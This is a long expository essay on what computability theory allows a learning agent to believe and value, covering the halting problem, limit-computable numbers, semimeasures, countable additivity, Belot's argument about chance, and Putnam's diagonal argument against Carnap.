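# What computability allows a learning agent to believe and to value

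## What does it mean for a belief or a value to be computable?

Bayesian decision theory describes a rational agent by a probability measure and a utility function. The measure gives the agent's degree of belief in every event, and the utility function assigns a number to every way the world could go, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent conditions the measure on what it observes, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Classical theory places no limit on how hard these numbers are to calculate, but an agent that runs as a program is limited to what programs can compute. Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies that limit.

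Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate them. As Lopez-Wild points out in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, each computable number needs at least one program to calculate it, and there are only countably many programs, but the real numbers are uncountable. If an agent picked its degree of belief in rain at random from the interval between 0 and 1, it would with probability 1 pick a number that no program can calculate. Faster hardware would not help, because the argument does not depend on speed or memory. Lopez-Wild concludes that such limits apply to every real reasoner, assuming that none is more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

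We need the halting problem to identify a specific uncomputable number and to show that anyone would want one, because the counting argument does neither.

### Programs that never stop

Here, a program is a finite text in some fixed programming language, run on a machine with unlimited memory and time. Because the texts are finite, we can number them, ordering them from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever because they are stuck in a loop or searching for something that does not exist.

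The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No program solves it correctly in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. To see why, assume that a program called Decide does. Given the text of any program p and any input x, Decide always stops, printing "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it does not. We could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program p and uses Decide to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no". Suppose we run Contrary on its own text. If it stops, Decide printed "no", and if it loops forever, Decide printed "yes". Decide is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

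Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top, where the program and the input are the same. Many impossibility theorems about beliefs are proved the same way. Their proofs assume a program that succeeds in every case, then use that program to construct a case in which it fails.

Half of the halting problem is easy, because we can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. If it never stops, no amount of waiting will establish that.

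### Error bound, one-sided bound, no bound

We can encode this asymmetry in a single number. Let H be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n such that the n-th program halts when run with no input. If programs 1 and 3 halt and program 2 does not, the sum begins 1/2 + 0 + 1/8. The n-th binary digit of H is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

A program can approach H from below. At stage t it runs the first t programs for t steps each and adds up 2⁻ⁿ for each program n that has stopped. The total, H(t), never falls as t grows, and it converges to H because every program that halts does so after finitely many steps and is counted from then on. Suppose that after a thousand stages only programs 1 and 3 have stopped, so the total is 0.625. Then H is at least 0.625. But program 2 is still running, and if it ever stops, even at stage 10¹⁰⁰, it will add 0.25 to the total.

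No program can approximate H to every requested precision. If one could, we could use it to decide whether program 10 ever stops. We would request a rational number q within 2⁻¹¹ of H, then calculate H(1), H(2) and so on until a total exceeds q − 2⁻¹¹. This must happen, because the totals converge to H and H exceeds q − 2⁻¹¹. That total is less than 2⁻¹⁰ below H. If program 10 has not stopped by then, it never will, because its stopping would add 2⁻¹⁰ and carry the total past H. The same steps would decide whether any other program stops, so a program for H would solve the halting problem.

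Numbers like H are the reason for distinguishing three grades, according to what an observer knows after a finite time.

A real number is computable if some program, given any precision ε, prints a rational number within ε of it and stops. Lopez-Wild's example is π. When a program has printed 3.1415, we know that π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416, and the next digit makes that interval ten times narrower.

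A number is lower semicomputable if some program prints an endless sequence of rational numbers that never falls and that converges to it. Each rational is a lower bound, but the observer does not know how far it is from the limit. H is lower semicomputable. The number 1 − H is upper semicomputable, which means that some program prints a sequence of rationals that never rises and that converges to it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) notes that a number with both properties is computable, because one can run the two approximations side by side and stop when they differ by less than ε.

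A number is limit-computable if some program prints a sequence of rational numbers that converges to it in any manner. In a variant of the running example, even-numbered programs add 2⁻ⁿ when they halt and odd-numbered programs subtract it. The running total still converges, but the next change may go either way, so the current total is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the limit. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe this kind of convergence as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

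The grades apply to functions as well as to single numbers, provided that one program serves for all inputs. The following function shows that the third grade is wider than the second. Let f(2n) be 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it does not, and let f(2n + 1) be 1 − f(2n). A program can guess every value of f correctly in the limit. But f is not lower semicomputable, because a rising approximation to f(2n + 1) would pass 1/2 exactly when the n-th program never halts. We could then decide the halting problem by running the n-th program alongside the approximation and waiting for either the program to halt or the approximation to pass 1/2. f is not upper semicomputable either, because a falling approximation to f(2n) would also let us decide the halting problem.

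Terminology varies between papers. Hutter calls a function "estimable" if it has an error bound, "enumerable" if it has a rising approximation, and "approximable" if it meets only the weakest grade. He reserves "recursive" for functions whose values a program can print exactly, as fractions. Wyeth and colleagues likewise reserve "computable" for exact calculation and find its looser use ambiguous. Lopez-Wild uses "computable" for numbers with an error bound, as this report does from here on.

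| Term | What the program does | What one has at a finite stage | Other names in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| computable | prints a value within any ε asked for, then stops | an error bound | estimable, sometimes recursive |
| lower semicomputable | prints values that never fall and that converge | a lower bound | enumerable |
| limit-computable | prints values that converge | no bound | approximable |

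### Layers of halting oracle

Some problems are harder than the halting problem, and the arithmetical hierarchy ranks them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines its levels by alternating quantifiers. "The n-th program halts" means that there is a number t such that program n stops within t steps, and a program can check this for any particular t. Problems with a single "there is" in front of a checkable condition make up the level Σ⁰₁. Those with a single "for all", such as "the n-th program never halts", make up Π⁰₁.

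The second level has two quantifiers. "Program n stops on every input" means that for all inputs x there is a t such that program n stops on x within t steps, which puts it in Π⁰₂. "Program n stops on only finitely many inputs" means that there is a bound such that for all inputs x above it and all t, program n has not stopped on x within t steps, which puts it in Σ⁰₂. A problem is in Δ⁰ₙ if it has both a Σ⁰ₙ and a Π⁰ₙ form. Δ⁰₁ contains exactly the problems that a program can decide.

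A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers, for any ordinary program, whether it halts. Emil Post proved that a problem is in Δ⁰₂ exactly when a program with access to a halting oracle can decide it. Programs with this access have their own halting problem, which none of them can decide. By the same theorem, programs with access to an oracle for this second halting problem can decide exactly the problems in Δ⁰₃.

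Δ⁰₂ can also be described without a halting oracle, which nobody can build. According to the limit lemma, a problem is in Δ⁰₂ exactly when an ordinary program can make successive guesses that converge to the right answer for each instance. *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* (Goldfarb, 2025) credits the lemma to Joseph Shoenfield. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam both published papers on this class of problems in 1965. Putnam's paper, *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, starts from decision procedures that may revise their answer any finite number of times without indicating which revision is the last. Anyone who trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and ends up right, but, as Putnam writes, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

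The proof has two directions. Suppose first that the guesses g(x, 1), g(x, 2) and so on converge to a yes or a no. At each stage, put to the halting oracle a small program that searches for a later, different guess and stops if it finds one. As long as the oracle's answer is "halts", go on to the next stage. When the answer is "never halts", the current guess is final. (For a real number, let the search look for a later guess that differs by more than ε.)

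Now suppose a program decides the problem using a halting oracle. Without the oracle, we can simulate the program for t steps, for larger and larger t. Whenever the program queries the oracle about some program p, we answer "halts" if p stops within t steps and "never halts" otherwise. With the real oracle, the program makes only finitely many queries before it finishes. So once t is large enough, our answers to those queries are all correct, and the simulation gives the right result from then on.

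Even with a cap on the number of revisions, an observer may be unable to tell whether the current guess is final. The halting problem needs at most one revision, because a procedure can guess "no" and switch to "yes" if the program stops. An observer who sees "no" still cannot tell whether the guess will change. Putnam proved that the problems solvable with a fixed cap on revisions are exactly the finite Boolean combinations of Σ⁰₁ problems, which do not include every Δ⁰₂ problem.

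Higher levels of the arithmetic hierarchy require nested limits. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) showed in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* that repeating Gold's limit operation yields the whole hierarchy above its first level. For a problem in Δ⁰₃, a program can fill in a table of guesses in which every row converges and the limits of the rows converge to the right answer. For some of these problems, no program can print a single sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer.

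Leike and Hutter place a real-valued function f in the hierarchy by asking whether f(x) exceeds a rational number q. If f is lower semicomputable, this question is in Σ⁰₁, because a program can compute rising approximations to f(x) and answer yes once one passes q. If f is computable by the table's definition, error bounds decide the question whenever f(x) differs from q, but they never confirm that the two are equal. Leike and Hutter use a slightly stricter definition, under which f is computable only if a program decides the question for every q. The difference matters when an agent has to find out whether two actions are equally good.

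The usefulness of a limit-computable answer depends on its purpose. Leike and Hutter compare the program that produces it to an anytime algorithm: one can interrupt it at any point and take the preliminary answer, which will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, though nobody knows how long that is. They require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit-computable, arguing that ordinary machines cannot approach anything higher. Convergence is enough for this purpose, since they want a target for programs to approach. Lopez-Wild works with machines that may never take back a printed symbol, and argues that if they could, the output at a finite time would carry no certain information about the result, making the computation useless. An agent must act at some finite time, and Lopez-Wild is right that the output of a limit computation at that time gives it no certain information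 about the result.

### Beliefs about histories

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation from the world, each from a finite list. A history is a sequence of these actions and observations, finite if it covers what has happened so far and infinite if it covers everything that will ever happen. For now, we ignore the actions, so a history is just a string of observed symbols.

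There are uncountably many infinite histories, too many to list with a probability for each, so the standard approach assigns probabilities only to finite histories. For a finite string x, μ(x) is the probability that the full history begins with x. Two conditions make μ a measure: the empty history has probability 1, and the probabilities of all one-step continuations of x add up to μ(x). By a classical theorem, these values determine the probability of every event built from events of the form "the history begins with x" by countable unions and complements. For a fair coin, μ(x) is 2⁻ⁿ for every string x of length n. A belief is thus a function from finite strings to real numbers, and the three grades apply to it directly. The measure μ is computable if a program, given x and ε, prints μ(x) to within ε.

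A utility function takes an entire infinite history as input, and no program can read all of it. In the standard model, which Lopez-Wild sets out, a program reads the history symbol by symbol from an endless tape, so at any time it has read only a finite beginning. A program computes a utility function u if, for any history and any ε > 0, it gives a value within ε of the true one after reading some finite beginning of that history.

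A computable function must be continuous, meaning that it gives nearly equal values to histories that agree for long enough. For an infinite history of 0s and 1s, let u be the sum of 2⁻ᵗ over all times t at which a 1 occurs. The first ten symbols determine u to within 2⁻¹⁰, so a program that needs no more precision can stop there. Now let v be 1 if a 1 ever occurs and 0 otherwise. The function v is not computable, because even after a million 0s the next symbol may be a 1, so no finite beginning of the history of all 0s justifies a value near 0. It is only lower semicomputable, since a program can approximate it from below by printing 0 until a 1 occurs and 1 after that.

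### Probability that goes missing

A program that prints predictions may at some point stop printing them, and because of the halting problem, no general test can tell whether it will. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) conclude in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can pick out the programs that compute measures, so any list of all the hypotheses that programs can express must include some that are only semimeasures. In a measure, the weights of the continuations of a string x add up to exactly the weight of x, while in a semimeasure ν they add up to at most ν(x). The shortfall is called the semimeasure loss at x.

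Wyeth and Hutter give a simple example with binary strings. The empty string has weight 1, and every nonempty string has weight 2⁻⁽ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ⁺¹⁾. The strings 0 and 1 then have weight 1/4 each, so half of the probability is missing before the first symbol. No more is lost after that, because the weights of the two one-symbol extensions of any nonempty string add up to the weight of that string. For example, 00 and 01 have weight 1/8 each, which adds up to the weight of 0.

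One can read the missing half as a real chance that the sequence ends before its first symbol. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for each semimeasure with total weight 1, exactly one probability measure on finite and infinite sequences together fits this reading. In the example, this measure gives probability 1/2 to the empty sequence and spreads the other half over the infinite sequences as fair coin flips would. One can also read the loss as ignorance, meaning that the missing probability belongs somewhere among the infinite sequences but the semimeasure does not specify where. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of termination.

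Hutter shows that every lower semicomputable measure is computable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so lower bounds on the probabilities of the other strings give an upper bound on the probability of the one in question. This argument fails for semimeasures because the total is unknown, and a semimeasure can be lower semicomputable without being computable. The best-known example is Solomonoff's universal prior, a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

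### Policies and their value

Now bring the actions back. A policy π is a function from finite histories to the agent's next action. An environment ν gives a semimeasure over observations for each sequence of actions, with the condition that observations do not depend on actions that come later. In reinforcement learning, each observation arrives together with a number rₜ, the reward at step t. A discount function gives step t a weight γₜ ≥ 0, and the weights have a finite sum, as 2⁻ᵗ does, which keeps the total finite for bounded rewards. The value of π in ν is the expected discounted reward,

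V = Σₜ Σₕ γₜ · rₜ · ν^π(h),

where the inner sum runs over the histories h of length t, rₜ is the last reward in h, and ν^π(h) is the probability that π and ν together produce h. Seen as a function of the policy, V is the value function. With rewards between 0 and 1 and weights 2⁻ᵗ, everything after step 20 contributes less than one millionth, so a program can compute V whenever it can compute the policy, the rewards and the environment. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher value, and ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best attainable.

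This formula accounts for semimeasure loss without any special provision. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights 2⁻ᵗ, always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 has value 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the probability of reaching each further reward halves along with its weight. The formula treats a history that has ended as one with no further reward. A utility function in the general sense need not be a sum of rewards, so anyone who uses one with a semimeasure has to decide what value to give a history that breaks off.

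## Which probability measures can a computable agent hold?

A program can represent a measure by generating histories at random, as well as by calculating the probability of each finite string. Such a program tosses a fair coin as often as it needs to and prints symbols one after another, never erasing any. If it prints an infinite sequence with probability 1, the distribution of its output is a computable measure, and every computable measure can be generated this way. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) states the equivalence for a much wider class of spaces than sequences of symbols.

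Suppose such a program prints 0s and 1s, and we want to know μ(x), the probability that its output begins with a string x of length n. For larger and larger t, we run the program for t steps on each of the 2ᵗ possible results of the first t tosses and record, for every string of length n, the fraction of runs whose output already begins with it. These fractions rise toward the probabilities, which add up to 1 because the program almost surely prints n symbols eventually. Each fraction is therefore too low by at most 1 minus the sum of all the fractions. The same argument gives error bounds for any lower semicomputable measure.

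For the other direction, suppose μ describes a biased coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3. We read the fair tosses as the binary digits of a number u between 0 and 1, and print 1 if u is below 1/3 and 0 if it is above. If the first toss is 1, then u is at least 1/2, so we can print 0. If the first two tosses are both 0, then u is at most 1/4, so we can print 1. After a 0 and a 1, u may lie on either side of 1/3, so we keep tossing. For the second symbol, we cut each of the two intervals in the ratio 1 to 2, and we repeat this for each later symbol. The program gets stuck only if u is an endpoint of some interval, as 0.010101… = 1/3 is. There are only countably many endpoints, so this has probability 0. The same construction works for any computable measure, with intervals whose lengths are the probabilities μ(x).

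*Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) uses such programs to model a reasoner's uncertainty. The program generates possible worlds from random bits, and its output distribution is the reasoner's prior.

Both conditions on the program are needed. If it can stop printing, its output distribution is in general only a lower semicomputable semimeasure, as *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) explains. If it can change symbols that it has already printed, the distribution may be a measure that no program computes. For example, take H, the uncomputable number that encodes the halting problem, and its rising approximations H(t). Let a program print 1s while it generates the digits of a random u by coin tosses, and change every symbol to 0 if some H(t) exceeds u. Each symbol changes at most once. The final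 output is all 0s with probability H and all 1s with probability 1 − H, so even the probability that the first symbol is 0 is uncomputable. The paper shows that the output distribution is still computable if we can compute, for each position and each δ > 0, a step after which the symbol there changes with probability at most δ.

### Which single histories can have positive probability?

There are countably many programs, so there are countably many computable measures. But for every real number p between 0 and 1, there is a measure under which the symbols are independent and each is 1 with probability p, so there are uncountably many measures in total. Almost all of them are therefore uncomputable, and no computable agent can hold them.

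A computable agent also cannot give positive probability to a single infinite history unless some program prints that history. Rumyantsev and Shen credit this theorem to de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro and give a short proof. Suppose a computable measure μ gives probability ε > 0 to an infinite sequence ω, and let r be a rational number with r < ε < 2r (for ε = 0.3, r = 0.2 works). The probabilities of longer beginnings of ω fall toward ε, so some beginning w has μ(w) < 2r. From w on, a program can find each next symbol of ω by approximating the probabilities of both continuations until one exceeds r. This will be the correct continuation, since its probability is at least ε, and if the wrong one also exceeded r, the two together would exceed 2r, which is more than the probability of w.

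The proof shows that a program for ω exists, but it does not give a way to find w and r. It uses only lower bounds on μ, so it also holds for lower semicomputable semimeasures.

No program prints the binary digits of H, so every computable agent must give that sequence probability 0. Such an agent can still give positive probability to the set of all uncomputable histories. The fair-coin measure, for example, is computable and gives this set probability 1, even though it gives each single sequence probability 0. In Rumyantsev and Shen's terms, randomness can help a program to produce some sequence with a given property, although it does not help to produce one specific sequence.

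### A coin whose bias no program can calculate

Let a coin land 1 with probability H on each toss, independently of the other tosses. The true measure assigns probability H to the one-symbol string 1, so it is not computable. No computable agent can therefore start out with exactly true beliefs about this coin, although such an agent can still come to forecast it correctly.

Take an agent that considers all biases between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability it gives to a string with k ones and m zeros is the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ over all p, which is

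k! · m! / (k + m + 1)!

A program can calculate this fraction exactly, so the prior is computable. The agent's forecast that the next toss lands 1 is the value for the string with a 1 appended divided by the value for the string itself, which equals (k + 1)/(k + m + 2). After 70 ones in 100 tosses, the forecast is 71/102, or about 0.696. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of ones and the forecast both converge with probability 1 to the coin's bias, whatever it is, including H.

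An agent can learn from the true measure without being able to represent it. The uniform prior averages over uncountably many coins, almost all of which have an uncomputable bias and therefore an uncomputable measure. A program can still sample tosses from this prior by drawing a bias at random, digit by digit, because simulating any one toss almost surely takes only finitely many digits.

### Events without a deadline

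The number μ(x) is the probability of an event that we can decide from the first few observations. One can also derive the probabilities of events that no fixed number of observations decides from these numbers, but this requires taking a limit, which may not be computable.

The probability that a 1 ever appears is 1 minus the limit of μ(0), μ(00), μ(000) and so on. These values never rise, so 1 − μ(0), 1 − μ(00), … is a sequence of lower bounds that converges to the probability, which is therefore lower semicomputable. For some computable measures it is not computable. Suppose a program tosses a coin until it first lands heads and lets n be the number of tosses, so that n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. It then simulates the n-th program, printing a 0 at each step, and if the simulated program halts, it prints a 1 and then 0s forever. The output is always infinite once n is chosen, so its distribution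 is a computable measure. But the probability that a 1 ever appears is H. An agent with this prior can compute to any precision the probability that a 1 appears within the first million symbols, but not the probability that one ever appears.

Events defined with more quantifiers can have probabilities that are even harder to compute. Change the program so that it runs the n-th program on input 1, then on input 2 and so on, printing 0s while it waits and a 1 each time a run stops. The probability of infinitely many 1s is then the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over the programs that stop on every input. This number is not even limit-computable, because its binary digits encode the set of those programs, which is Π⁰₂ but not Δ⁰₂.

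Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* gives a condition under which an event's probability is computable. Suppose one program lists simple events that together make up the event, and another lists simple events that together make up its complement. Each list gives lower bounds on a probability, and because the two probabilities add up to 1, a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, so both are computable. "A 1 ever appears" fails the condition because no finite run of 0s establishes that a 1 will never come.

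### Must a computable agent's beliefs be countably additive?

All the measures above are countably additive, meaning that if countably many events are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that rationality requires this only for finitely many events, a condition called finite additivity. He imagined a fair lottery with one ticket for each natural number. The probabilities should sum to 1 because some ticket is certain to win, but they sum to infinity if every ticket has the same positive probability and to 0 if every ticket has probability 0. Countable additivity therefore rules out treating the tickets as equally likely, which de Finetti thought should be allowed. A probability that is only finitely additive can give each ticket probability 0 and the set of all tickets probability 1.

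Lopez-Wild's main theorem in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* is that every computable, finitely additive probability on a countably generated space is also countably additive. A space is countably generated if countably many events yield all the others through complements and countable unions. For example, the events "the history begins with x" generate the space of histories.

The proof uses the fact that computable functions are continuous. A set of tickets may be infinite, so a program has to read it as an endless code. Lopez-Wild encodes a set A as a list of facts of the form "A contains B" and "B contains A", where B is finite or cofinite (leaving out only finitely many tickets). If P is computable, sets whose codes agree for long enough must have similar probabilities. Countable additivity is also a kind of continuity, because a finitely additive P is countably additive exactly when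 P(Aₙ) converges to P(A) for every growing sequence of sets A₁, A₂, … whose union is A. Lopez-Wild infers that a computable probability is countably additive because it is continuous.

No program can compute de Finetti's probability for all sets of tickets. Given a code for the even numbers, such a program would eventually print a value meant to be within 1/4 of the correct one. By then it would have read only whether finitely many tickets are in the set. This information also fits a finite set, which has probability 0, and a cofinite set, which has probability 1. The program would print the same value for both, and no value is within 1/4 of both 0 and 1, so its answer would be wrong for at least one of them. De Finetti's probability exists on all sets of tickets, but the proof uses the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to construct it.

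Lopez-Wild uses the theorem and the principle that "ought" implies "can" to argue about which rational norms apply to bounded agents. The principle is disputed in epistemology. Jennifer Carr, who defends the study of ideally rational believers, rejects it for them. Carr objects that theories of limited reasoners excuse some shortcomings, such as a small memory, but not others, such as bias, and have no principled way to draw the line. David Thorstad replies that an agent's fixed cognitive architecture determines the line, though this makes what is rational vary from agent to agent. Lopez-Wild proposes a single limit for everyone: no real agent is obliged to meet a demand that no program can meet. On this view, bounded agents should have coherent credences, and the only coherent credences open to them are countably additive, so the norm for them is countable additivity rather than mere finite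 additivity. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) also argue, in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, that computable probability is a fitting model of such agents' credences.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on which events the agent has beliefs about and how they are coded. Suppose the agent considers only events that it can describe in a finite text, such as "ticket 3, 8 or 20 wins" or "any ticket except 5 wins". A program can read the text and print 0 if the set is finite and 1 if it is cofinite. This rule is trivially computable. It is finitely additive, because two cofinite sets always overlap, but it is not countably additive. We can extend it to every set that eventually repeats with a fixed period by giving each set the proportion of tickets it contains in the long run. An even ticket then wins with probability 1/2, a multiple of 3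 with probability 1/3, and any particular ticket with probability 0, which gives de Finetti much of what he wanted.

The rule for finite and cofinite sets is computable even with the endless codes. The code for a cofinite set eventually lists a cofinite subset of it, and the code for a finite set eventually lists a finite superset. A program can wait for whichever appears, then print 1 for a cofinite set or 0 for a finite one. The finite and cofinite sets form a countable algebra, so Lopez-Wild's theorem, which is stated for every countably generated algebra, is too broad. The proof assumes that an increasing sequence of sets always converges to its union in the topology behind the code. This fails for the sequence {1}, {1, 2} and so on, whose union is the set of all tickets. The code for that union includes "contains every ticket except the first", which is false of every set in the sequence.

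For beliefs about histories, the dispute over countable additivity does not arise if the agent considers only events that finitely many observations settle, because any finitely additive assignment to those events extends to exactly one countably additive measure. It does arise if the agent adds a belief about an event that could take infinitely many observations to settle. Let μ be an equal mixture of a history of all 0s and a fair coin. A countably additive agent with these beliefs gives the all-0 history probability 1/2. Another agent could agree with μ about every finite string but give the all-0 history probability 0. It would be certain that a 1 appears at some time, yet its probabilities for the possible times of the first 1 would add up to only 1/2. One may well call these beliefs irrational, but a program can hold them. "Ought implies can" is therefore an objection to de Finetti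 only if the agent must have beliefs about arbitrary infinite sets.

### From comparisons to numbers

People seldom have precise numbers for their beliefs, but they can often tell which of two events they consider more likely. Decision theorists have long derived the numbers from such comparisons. The classical theorems show that a probability measure matching these comparisons exists, but not how to calculate it. Lopez-Wild provides a method for calculating it.

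The theorem starts from a countable collection of simple events whose combinations a program can compute. The agent ranks all events by likelihood, from the impossible to the certain, with ties allowed. If B₁ and B₂ are disjoint, B₁ is at least as likely as A₁, and B₂ is at least as likely as A₂, then "B₁ or B₂" must be at least as likely as "A₁ or A₂". The ranking must also satisfy monotone continuity, which means that if every event in a growing sequence is at most as likely as B, so is their union. It must be atomless, meaning that every event more likely than the impossible one has a part that is less likely than the whole but still more likely than the impossible event. Finally, for each simple event, a program must be able to list the simple events that are strictly less likely and those that are strictly more likely, though it need not ever confirm a tie.

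Under these conditions, exactly one probability measure agrees with the ranking, that measure is computable, and a program can calculate it from the comparisons. The program divides the space of possibilities into equally likely pieces and measures other events against them. If there are eight pieces, and an event is more likely than two of them together but less likely than three, its probability lies between 2/8 and 3/8. Finer divisions narrow the range. Lopez-Wild takes the theorem to explain what it means for an agent to have computable beliefs, namely that a program can list the agent's comparisons.

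The theorem's conditions exclude some natural agents. An atomless prior gives every history probability 0, so the theorem does not apply to anyone who gives positive credence to an exact law that fixes the whole history, such as "the symbols alternate forever". The theorem also assumes monotone continuity, which de Finetti would not grant, so it offers no independent argument for countable additivity. Finally, it assumes a complete ranking, which few people have. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild uses algorithmic randomness to guide agents who are unsure which prior represents their beliefs to priors that all have a claim to represent them.

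### Can a computable agent defer to chance?

Some philosophers hold that rationality requires more than coherence. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, a person's credence in an event, given that its objective chance is 0.3, should be 0.3. Lewis was also a reductionist about chance, holding that facts about chance consist in patterns among ordinary events. On his Best System Account, the chances at a world are those given by the theory that best balances simplicity with informativeness about everything that happens there. In *That Does Not Compute*, Belot (2023) argues that the two views together can require a prior that no program computes.

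In Belot's model, a world is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and an account of chance assigns some or all worlds a probability measure, called the world's chance law. For each law λ, let Λ be the set of worlds where λ is the law. Under a weak form of the Principal Principle, a prior μ must satisfy μ(A | Λ) = λ(A) for every event A. A prior can do this for every law only if there are countably many laws, each law gives probability 1 to its own Λ, and the prior is a weighted sum of the laws, with every weight positive.

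Belot holds that any plausible version of the Best System Account obeys the following constraints. Only computable measures can be laws, because a scientific summary must be finite. A world must be algorithmically random with respect to its own law, because otherwise a long enough record would give a computable agent grounds to reject that law. Every computable sequence has some law, since the measure that puts all its probability on that sequence is at least a good candidate.

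Under these constraints, a prior that defers to chance must give positive probability to every computable sequence. Let S be a computable sequence with law λ. If λ gave S probability 0, a program could use the symbols of S to construct a test that S fails, so S would not be random with respect to λ. Hence λ gives S positive probability, and so does any prior that includes λ with positive weight.

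No computable prior gives positive probability to every computable sequence. Belot adapts a diagonal argument that Putnam published in 1963, and one version runs as follows. Given a computable prior μ that gives every finite binary string positive probability, we build a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step we calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that μ gives to the next symbol being 0. If the estimate is at most 0.5 we write 0, and otherwise we write 1. Either way, μ gave the symbol we wrote a probability of at most 0.6. The first n symbols therefore have probability at most 0.6ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so μ gives the whole sequence probability 0. Yet the sequence is computable, because this procedure computes it.

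This argument is more robust than the one about additivity because it uses only the probabilities of finite strings and needs no coding of infinite events. For the same reason, as Belot points out, it also applies to merely finitely additive priors. If such a prior gave positive probability to every computable sequence, so would the countably additive measure that agrees with it on finite strings.

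Belot considers several other responses. One could allow chance laws that give their own Λ a probability below 1, and ask credence to match λ(A | Λ) instead of λ(A), but the same problem returns. One could require deference only to laws whose Λ has positive prior probability. Belot rejects this as too weak, because an agent whose prior is concentrated on worlds without chances would satisfy the principle but could not learn anything about chance. One could also allow laws only for a family of computable sequences that a computable agent can learn to predict. In a sense, these are the families of sequences that programs can compute quickly, which suits Lewis's emphasis on simplicity. But the cut-off is arbitrary, because any such family remains learnable when we add finitely many more computable sequences.

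The remaining proposal requires only that forecasts of the next symbol converge to the chances. The uniform prior over biases meets this standard for every coin with a computable bias. Those coins were a separate problem for the original principle, because Belot shows that no computable measure is a weighted sum that gives all of them positive weight. But the weaker standard does not help with deterministic worlds, where convergence means that the forecast probability of the correct next symbol approaches 1. On the diagonal sequence, that probability never exceeds 0.6.

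One could also accept that rationality requires an uncomputable prior. Belot finds this no more satisfactory than a theory on which rational agents must solve the halting problem. A defender of ideal norms, such as Carr, could reply that we can still use an unattainable ideal to judge which attainable priors are better. That reply needs an account of how a computable prior can come closer to deferring to chance. One obvious way is to include more laws, but no computable prior is the best by this measure. Mixing any computable prior equally with the law of its own diagonal sequence produces another computable prior, which gives positive probability to one more computable world.

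## Can one prior cover every computable hypothesis?

An agent that starts with the uniform prior over biases can learn the bias of any coin, but it cannot learn that the symbols 0 and 1 alternate. On the sequence 010101…, it gives the first 0 probability 1/2, the 1 after it probability 1/3, the next 0 probability 1/2 and the next 1 probability 2/5. It never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2. The sequence is the diagonal sequence for that prior, because it always continues with the symbol that the prior makes less likely, or with 0 if there is a tie. The prior gives the first 20 symbols a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, while the hypothesis that the symbols alternate, starting with 0, gives them probability 1.

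Suppose we mix the prior equally with this hypothesis. The first symbol is now 0 with probability 3/4, so the new diagonal sequence begins with 1. That rules out the alternating hypothesis, and only the old prior determines the later predictions, so the full sequence is 10010101…, a 1 and a 0 followed by the alternating pattern. An agent with the mixed prior never learns this sequence. We can add it as a hypothesis too, and then the next one, but each new prior is computable and so has its own diagonal sequence.

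### Putnam against Carnap

Putnam devised the diagonal argument as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define the degree to which any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam held that such a definition must eventually detect every computable pattern, as scientists would. If the pattern is real, the probability of its next instance must rise above 1/2 after enough instances and stay there. He also required that a program be able to calculate these probabilities. No definition can meet both demands, because a program that calculates the probabilities can also write out a sequence whose next term never has a probability above 1/2. Putnam concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

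Carnap replied that some patterns are not worth detecting. Putnam's example was the law that exactly the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider it. He wanted to allow only laws of finite span, under which the probability of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This restriction avoids the contradiction. One computable prior can learn every law of finite span, by giving each span a positive weight and treating the unknown probabilities as we treated the coin's bias, so its diagonal sequence obeys no such law. But Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, and that a formula meant to reconstruct those methods should also be able to establish it.

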